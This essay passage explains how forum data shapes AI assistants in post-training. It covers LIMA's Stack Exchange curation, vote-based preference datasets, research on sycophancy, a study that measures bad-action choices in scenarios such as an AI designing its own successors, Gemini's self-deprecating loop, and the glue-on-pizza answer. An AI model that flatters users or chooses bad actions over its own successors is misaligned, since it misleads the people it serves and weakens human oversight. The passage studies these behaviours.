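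### Forum answers in post-training

Forum text can also reappear in post-training, usually in a much tidier form. In 2023, Meta researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples to build an assistant called LIMA. Four hundred of the examples were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and 150 came from r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories from prompts posted by other users.

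The researchers chose highly rated Stack Exchange answers and discarded any that were short, used the first person or referred to other answers. These rules would exclude replies like "Not in July", "I had this problem last year" and "as Tom said above". The remaining text had the knowledge and layout of a good forum answer, but little sign that its writer had been talking to anyone. Forums could therefore have partly shaped an assistant's long, impersonal, well-ordered answers, even though those answers look nothing like a thread.

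The researchers later added 30 multi-turn conversations to the training data. They adapted 20 from Stack Exchange comments, which they edited to sound like an assistant, and wrote the other ten themselves. The share of excellent replies in live conversations rose from 45% to 76%. The test covered only ten conversations, and the Stack Exchange examples can't account for all of the improvement because the researchers' own examples were added too. Still, the result suggests that a small number of edited threads can noticeably change how a model converses if they are added at the end of training.

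Forum data also re-enters training through votes. In 2021, Anthropic researchers trained models to predict which of two answers people would prefer, first using votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit, then comparisons by paid workers. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs two Reddit replies to the same post and treats the one with more votes as better. It includes a pair only if the higher-voted reply was posted later, because earlier replies have more time to collect votes. In the tomato thread, Omar's aphid advice has 12 votes and Tom's has five. The dataset would count this as a preference for Omar's advice if he replied after Tom, and would otherwise omit the pair.

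Forum voters are usually bystanders, while someone rating an assistant's answer is often in the position of the person receiving it. This difference could greatly affect how readily assistants agree with users. Bystanders on r/AmITheAsshole vote for blunt verdicts. In the 2025 experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 1,604 people either imagined being a poster there or discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. They rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality than critical ones, and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice.

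Training on the second kind of preference would favour flattery, and existing data shows some sign of this. Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers in all three models' preference datasets leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones. On their benchmarks, though, preference training added little to the sycophancy the models had already learned from demonstrations. Other language models that had been through preference training wrote many of those demonstrations, so the preference for flattery may have come from their training.

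### Which effects of pretraining survive

Post-training may change a model so much that the manner of the forums hardly matters by the time anyone talks to it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this in *Alignment Pretraining*, although they varied text about AI systems, not forum threads. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. For some models, they filtered out discussion of AI, and for others they added machine-written documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI behaves well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

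The models then chose between two actions in situations such as designing their own successors. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The finished assistants had a prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Change to the training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
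| Badly behaved AIs added near the end | 67% | 42% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |

Stories about well-behaved AIs still had a large effect after post-training, but most of the variation in the models' personalities disappeared. Before post-training, the models differed somewhat in Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, as measured by multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, psychopathy stayed somewhat higher in two groups of models, a result that Tice and colleagues consider inconclusive.

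The evidence that post-training erases manners but leaves decisions unchanged is thin, although fine-tuning's suppression of the impoliteness vector is consistent with it. The added documents had been written to influence the decisions in the test, so their effects on decisions were stronger to begin with. Agreeableness, the trait closest to the habits discussed here, barely differed between the base models, and the researchers didn't measure it after post-training. They also trained only one model on each mixture.

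As in the 4chan experiment, models that saw bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than models that saw none. When the same kind of text came only near the end of pretraining, the damage remained. Hostile forum posts could therefore affect the finished assistant quite differently depending on whether they are spread through the corpus or concentrated in midtraining.

### Two popular explanations

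When an assistant behaves oddly, people often blame Reddit or Stack Overflow. In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted screenshots of the model repeatedly calling itself a failure and a disgrace after it failed to fix a piece of code. Some commenters guessed that it had learned this from frustrated programmers. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix.

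The only evidence for the commenters' theory was that Gemini sounded like a programmer in despair. Programmers write such things on forums, but also in code comments, blogs and chat logs, and characters in novels despair too. The repetition can be explained without forums. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT could also "easily get stuck in a loop", and once a model has written the same sentence twice, its tendency to copy earlier text makes it more likely to write it a third time. Forum text might explain the choice of words, but outsiders can't check because Google hasn't published Gemini's training data.

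The glue-on-pizza case has much better evidence. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, advised a user whose cheese kept sliding off to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. Readers soon found a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier that recommended the same amount of glue. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, acknowledged that some of the bad answers had come from sarcastic posts on discussion forums.

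The pizza answer matches the forum comment too closely to be a coincidence. But AI Overviews draw on pages that the search engine finds when someone asks a question, so the model could have used the joke without having trained on it. Removing the comment from the pretraining data would not have prevented the answer.
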